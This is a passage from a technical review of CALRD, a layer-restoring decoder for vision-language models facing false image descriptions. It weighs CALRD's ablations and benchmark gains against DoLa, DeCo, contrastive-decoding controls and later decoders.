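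Part of the gap arises because the 85% covers only items that passed the five-trial filter with the true description, while the accuracy test covers all items. LLaVA-1.6 got about 3,440 items wrong, and only 2,506 items passed the filter, so at least 27% of its errors were on items the 85% doesn't cover. For LLaVA-1.5, the share is at least 68%. Many of those errors may be failures of perception, in which case there is no right answer in the middle layers to restore.

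CALRD looks more effective when its gain is compared with the accuracy lost to the false statement. LLaVA-1.6 scores 12.5 points lower with the false description than with the true one, and CALRD recovers 7.2 of those points. Qwen3-VL loses almost 16 points and recovers only 1.8. LLaVA-1.5 loses only 2.5 points but gains 5.7, so it scores higher on false descriptions with CALRD than on true ones without it. Some of its gain is therefore probably unrelated to the false statement. Running CALRD on the true descriptions would show how much, but Li and colleagues don't report that test.

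The net figures also don't show whether CALRD loses any correct answers. A gain of 7 in 100 could mean 7 repairs and no losses, or 12 repairs and 5 losses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counts repairs and losses separately for a related method in language-only models, using 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. Among the settings that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, the best had a net gain of only 2 to 4 answers.

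Finally, many of the shifts may not be overrides, because the 85% can include items where the claimed answer led throughout, which leaves CALRD no image answer to restore. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how often a strong image answer exists, though it tested counting questions where the image conflicted with the model's memory. When Qwen models answered from memory, trained probes had assigned the number in the image a probability above 50% at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. CALRD may not be able to use everything those probes detect.

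More random answers could also explain some of the gains on PhD-icc. Three of the models start below 50%, so if each yes-no question counts separately, anything that makes their answers more random will raise their scores. Reversing a random 19% of LLaVA-1.5's answers would produce the same gain as CALRD. Randomness can't explain the gains of the two Qwen models, which start above 50%.

### What happens when the correction is less selective

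Li and colleagues removed parts of CALRD one at a time in tests on LLaVA-1.6. POPE, the second test in the table, consists of questions about whether an object is in the picture.

| Version | Conflict-VQA accuracy | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy decoding | 42.3% | 85.4 |
| Full CALRD | 49.5% | 88.2 |
| Without anchor confidence | 47.3% | 87.5 |
| Without retention | 45.1% | 86.6 |
| Fixed layer at 75% of depth | 45.9% | 87.1 |

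If one word ranks first at both layers, it also ranks first in any blend of them. Under greedy decoding, CALRD can therefore change the next word only where the two layers rank different words first. Leaving out retention presumably means setting $1-\rho$ to 1, which strengthens the correction and moves more answers towards the transition layer's choice. Accuracy then falls by 4.4 points, so these extra changes make more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

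The extra changes come mostly from cases where the transition-layer word lost only part of its probability. When the word lost nearly all its probability, $1-\rho$ was already close to 1. A partial loss thus seems to be a correction by the late layers more often than a mistake, which supports Li and colleagues' decision to intervene selectively. It also means that disagreement between a middle layer and the output is not by itself a sign of override.

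The choice of layer matters about as much. The fixed layer provides only half of the full gain, even though it is at the median depth of the transition.

### DoLa and DeCo

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), a method designed for language models, does nearly the opposite of CALRD. It subtracts an earlier layer's scores from the last layer's, which favours words that gained probability in the later layers. "Brown" is such a word for the banana prompt, so if late override is common, DoLa should make the output worse.

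DoLa lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy from 39.61% to 32.72% on Conflict-VQA and from 41.08% to 32.65% on PhD-icc, as late override predicts. But it raised the other four models' accuracy on Conflict-VQA by 0.5 to 3.9 points, which counts against late override. The prediction depends, however, on which earlier layer DoLa contrasts with the final one. DoLa would help the image answer if the claimed answer had a larger lead at the earlier layer than at the final one, as it might on items where the model favoured the text from the start. Li and colleagues don't say which layers their DoLa runs used.

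DeCo, the decoder that Wang and colleagues built for image captioning, is closer to CALRD. It takes the words that are still plausible at the last layer and finds the layer between 20 and 28 at which one of them reaches the highest probability. It then adds that layer's logits to the final ones:

$$z' = z_{\text{last}} + \alpha \, p_{\max}\, z_{\text{anchor}}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of any word at the chosen layer, and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0.1 and 0.6. DeCo has no equivalent of retention, so it applies its correction even when the leading word survived. A word that has dropped to about tenth place, as "yellow" did, may also be too implausible to influence which layer DeCo picks.

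On Conflict-VQA, DeCo raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points in InstructBLIP and the two LLaVA models, but lowered it by 1.8 points in Qwen2.5-VL and by 0.3 in Qwen3-VL. Wang and colleagues chose layers 20 to 28 for models with 32 layers and warn that other model families need different layers. Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers, so the default range would reach its last layer. If Li and colleagues kept that range, that could explain the drop.

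Li and colleagues also report a lower POPE score for DeCo than its inventors, Wang and colleagues, did. For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, Li and colleagues give DeCo 83.8, just below CALRD's 84.5, while Wang and colleagues give it 86.7. Both papers report the same scores for plain decoding (82.2) and DoLa (83.2).

Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that the choice of layer matters. Using layers 20 to 28 substantially reduced the number of invented objects in captions, while using layers 1 to 16 or 29 to 32 hardly reduced it. Shifting the chosen layer at random by up to five places made captions worse in all four of their models. These results fit the idea that the later middle layers hold useful information, but the captioning tests did not give the models false claims about the image.

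### Gains on questions without false claims

POPE consists of questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", where the object may or may not be present. Its prompts contain no false descriptions, yet CALRD raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall for "yes" answers, by 1.5 to 5.4 points under greedy decoding. Li and colleagues suggest that late override may also occur when the text and image don't conflict. If so, CALRD repairs a general fault in late layers, and its success with false descriptions is weaker evidence about how models handle false text.

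A simpler possibility is that the decoder shifts the balance between "yes" and "no" answers. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) shows this with visual contrastive decoding, which compares the model's scores for the original picture with those for a distorted one. On one part of POPE, the method raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time, the method raised that share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

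Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, replaced the whole correction with a single constant that contains no information about any image. They added it to the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores on all 9,000 questions. In LLaVA-1.5, the best constant reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for plain greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They didn't test CALRD, DoLa or DeCo, but CALRD's gains on POPE need to be checked against the same control, along with the share of "yes" answers before and after the correction.

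Zhang ran the closest independent test of restoring a middle-layer answer, and the results point to the same problem. Zhang added the logits of layer 12 to LLaVA-1.5's final logits on 200 POPE errors. This corrected 122 of the 142 errors (86%) in which the model had wrongly answered "no" after a middle layer ranked "yes" first. But it also corrected 6 of the 7 wrong "no" answers for which no middle layer had ranked "yes" first, and none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. Simply raising the score for "yes" could have had the same effect.

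Choosing the errors to correct also required knowing the right answers. When Zhang applied a single correction to the whole benchmark, accuracy did not improve. CALRD may do better because it usually uses a much later layer, where more image evidence has reached the answer position.

A preference for "yes" can't explain results on captions. Under greedy decoding, CALRD lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object from 45.0% to 35.7% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 58.8% to 40.2% in InstructBLIP. Li and colleagues also used greedy decoding for the baseline. This matters because Bendre and colleagues found that gains in captioning often come from comparing a new method with random sampling, when plain greedy decoding would do as well. But a caption that names fewer objects also has fewer chances to name an absent one, and Li and colleagues don't report how long the captions were or how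 many real objects they mentioned.

### Later decoders

No independent replication of CALRD seems to have appeared by December 2026, though researchers have continued to build decoders on related ideas. In *LISA*, Guo, Man and colleagues (2026) give a fixed weight of 0.6 to a selected earlier layer or a mixture of layers and 0.4 to the last layer, without first checking whether a confident answer has disappeared. They also rescale attention, and report up to 4.5% better F1 on POPE. They found that correct words split into several tokens, such as "c" and "ake" for "cake", can show the same high probabilities in deep layers as invented objects do, so a late rise in probability is an unreliable sign that an object is invented.

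*Seeing Right but Saying Wrong* (2026) describes another decoder that needs no training. The decoder averaged 57.71 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 55.90 for DoLa, but the difference on LLaVA-1.6-7B was only 0.57 points.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (Tong, Xia and Zhou, 2025) uses a similar name for a different technique, which contrasts early and late layers of the image encoder. Its gains on POPE are therefore not evidence about how the language model's late layers affect an answer.
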